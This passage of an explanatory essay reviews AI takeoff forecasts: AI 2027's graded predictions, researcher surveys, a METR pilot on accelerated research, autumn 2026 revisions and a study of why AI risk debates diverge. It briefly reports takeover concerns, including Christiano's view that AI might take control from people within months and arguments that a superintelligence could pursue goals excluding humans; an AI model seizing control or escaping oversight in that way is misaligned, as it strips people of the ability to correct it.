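Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has one of the best-known records in AI forecasting. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. According to the website of *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, the essay anticipated models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. This is impressive, but the list of successes comes from his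 own project. The story also ends in 2026, before AGI arrives, so it can't be used to test a forecast of takeoff.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the later scenario more systematically in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared measures such as benchmark scores with the scenario's figures and found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75 percent. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

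That calculation assumes that a scenario that overestimated the speed of benchmark progress will overestimate the speed of takeoff by the same proportion. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic as much as *AI 2027* had expected it to five months later. So the scenario overestimated the pace of benchmark progress but underestimated how soon AI would speed up research, which suggests that accuracy about one is a poor guide to accuracy about the other.

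### What AI researchers expect

The most recent detailed evidence about researchers' views on an intelligence explosion comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it were the natural result of automating research, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how quickly. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

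These 25 people don't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many because they had published on self-improving AI or another participant had recommended them, and only 14 percent agreed to talk. The interviews can show how researchers reason, but we can't use them to estimate what share of the field expects an explosion.

In larger but older surveys, AI Impacts has repeatedly asked published AI researchers about the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 51 percent of those asked thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly right, and in 2022, 54 percent did. The question is about what would happen once AI does nearly all of this work, so someone could accept the argument and still expect such AI to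 be a century away.

Even earlier, in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts about takeoff itself. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted online in 2025, gives the results. Participants had to assume that AI could already do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent. Few experts then expected a takeoff as fast as those in today's forecasts.

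In a survey of 475 people published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents had to decide what counted as a current approach. Someone who had in mind only larger models trained on more text could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reinforcement learning to lead to AGI.

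The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance to the full automation of labour only by 2116. AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Yet in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the time that businesses need to adopt AI. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so such a large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

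In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, and a researcher could hold it while thinking a fast takeoff has only a 5 percent chance.

### Forecasts of faster research

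METR (2025) asked about acceleration directly in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress at least three times as fast at some point before 2029. This meant that "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms, would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

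The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. METR then asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. The two groups mostly agreed about what would follow from such AI, so much of their original disagreement seems to have been about whether AI would become that good.

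The superforecasters and experts disagreed about the consequences. METR asked them about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. They still disagreed when asked to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change the world, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such effects. Cowen expects slow change for similar reasons.

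The study had only 18 participants, so a few people could have shifted these medians, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The study is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for its probabilities.

### Who changed their minds in autumn 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several prominent forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most visibly, after a year of smaller revisions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed the dates but acknowledged a serious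 weakness in their method. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In November, all of the project's forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a good chance of a takeoff lasting months.

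Lifland and colleagues based the new dates on several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

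The last method relies on Lifland and colleagues' model, which may be wrong. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it apparently was in November. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong. If the model was wrong, the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons, and what they predict afterward may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

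Paul Christiano's change of view is more surprising, because in 2021 he argued for a gradual takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks it is possible that AI will take control from people within six to twelve months, and wants a pause in development. His new forecast also leaves little time for the surge in economic growth that he expected in 2021 to come first.

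Dwarkesh Patel had spent much of the previous eighteen months arguing that models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks that AI good at machine-learning research will make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which took about six years. One objection is that progress depends on better data. In response, Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than design did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text, and machine-learning researchers can make these improvements without being experts in other fields. If so, AI that does machine-learning research could make them too. That weakens Millidge's objection to the growth models,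 although the study covered only public data sets.

The best-known warning, which GovAI summarises in its policy briefing, is a paper released on September 28, before METR published its findings. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that more than twenty people wrote it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They warn that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

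The paper warns that an intelligence explosion is possible but doesn't predict one. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, its authors call an explosion far from certain and say that a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs or work that is hard to automate could prevent one. Many sceptics could accept all of this and differ from the authors mainly on how likely such obstacles are to prevent an explosion.

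### Who did not

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also wonders why METR's report changed so many minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. The report gave people who had believed the companies little reason to revise their forecasts, but it was an outside check and therefore new evidence for everyone else, even though Anthropic had redacted much of it.

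Others, including Noah Smith and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, still doubted in November that an explosion was coming. Naam published his sceptical case the day before the September paper and several weeks before METR's findings, so it wasn't a reply to either.

People who accept the same evidence can also interpret it differently. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see AI's role in research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others compare it to the arrival of modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people more productive without taking over their work.

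### Why the record doesn't cover takeoff

Two forecasters can agree about every benchmark until AGI arrives, yet one might expect AI to level off slightly above the best humans while the other expects an intelligence explosion. Their track records so far would not show which to trust. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check its methods. The closest thing to a test of takeoff forecasting is the AI Futures Project's prediction of how much AI would speed up research, which was too low if METR is right.

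Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same benchmark results and often each other's forecasts. Field and colleagues note that *AI 2027* has gained traction among AI researchers, who also answer expert surveys. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, think the move towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it.

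A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 3.6. With a correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.2, so the other nine add almost nothing to the first. Nobody has measured the correlation for takeoff forecasts, but several of the people who revised theirs in November were reacting to the same report about one company.

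Incentives could bias forecasts. AI companies raise money from investors who hope for powerful AI, and organisations that warn about AI attract more attention and donations when the danger seems close. Sceptics can have a reputation to defend. These incentives are a reason to check forecasts against evidence from people with nothing to gain, but they don't show that a forecast is wrong. Company leaders had some of the strongest incentives to exaggerate, yet they did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison.

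In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, said it was hard to predict exactly how much automating research would accelerate progress. They also said there was a real risk that AI would advance too rapidly for people to understand or control.

### Which disagreements are about intelligence?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where arguments about AI diverge. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and premises. On the risk of human extinction, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. They then identified "root" disagreements, which would remain if speakers settled their other differences.

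| Subject of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the premises used |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions (the remainder) | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Disputes about the meaning of the word "intelligence" seem to play a small part, since they would count as disputes about definitions. But some disputes about causes depend on the nature of intelligence. Pessimists often argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Some optimists replied that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. A good theory of intelligence could help settle whether such drives tend to come with high ability. It would help much less in settling whether breakthroughs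 spread quickly between companies, or whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. The models also had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions. Speakers left about 40 percent of their definitions unstated, so the method could miss some disagreements about what intelligence is. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't test how well the models had classified the disagreements.

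In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues examined the views of Yann LeCun, who thinks AI's dangers are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They found that one of the root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy was whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the two men's other disagreements followed from it, so evidence about the speed of takeoff would settle more between them than an agreed definition of intelligence would.
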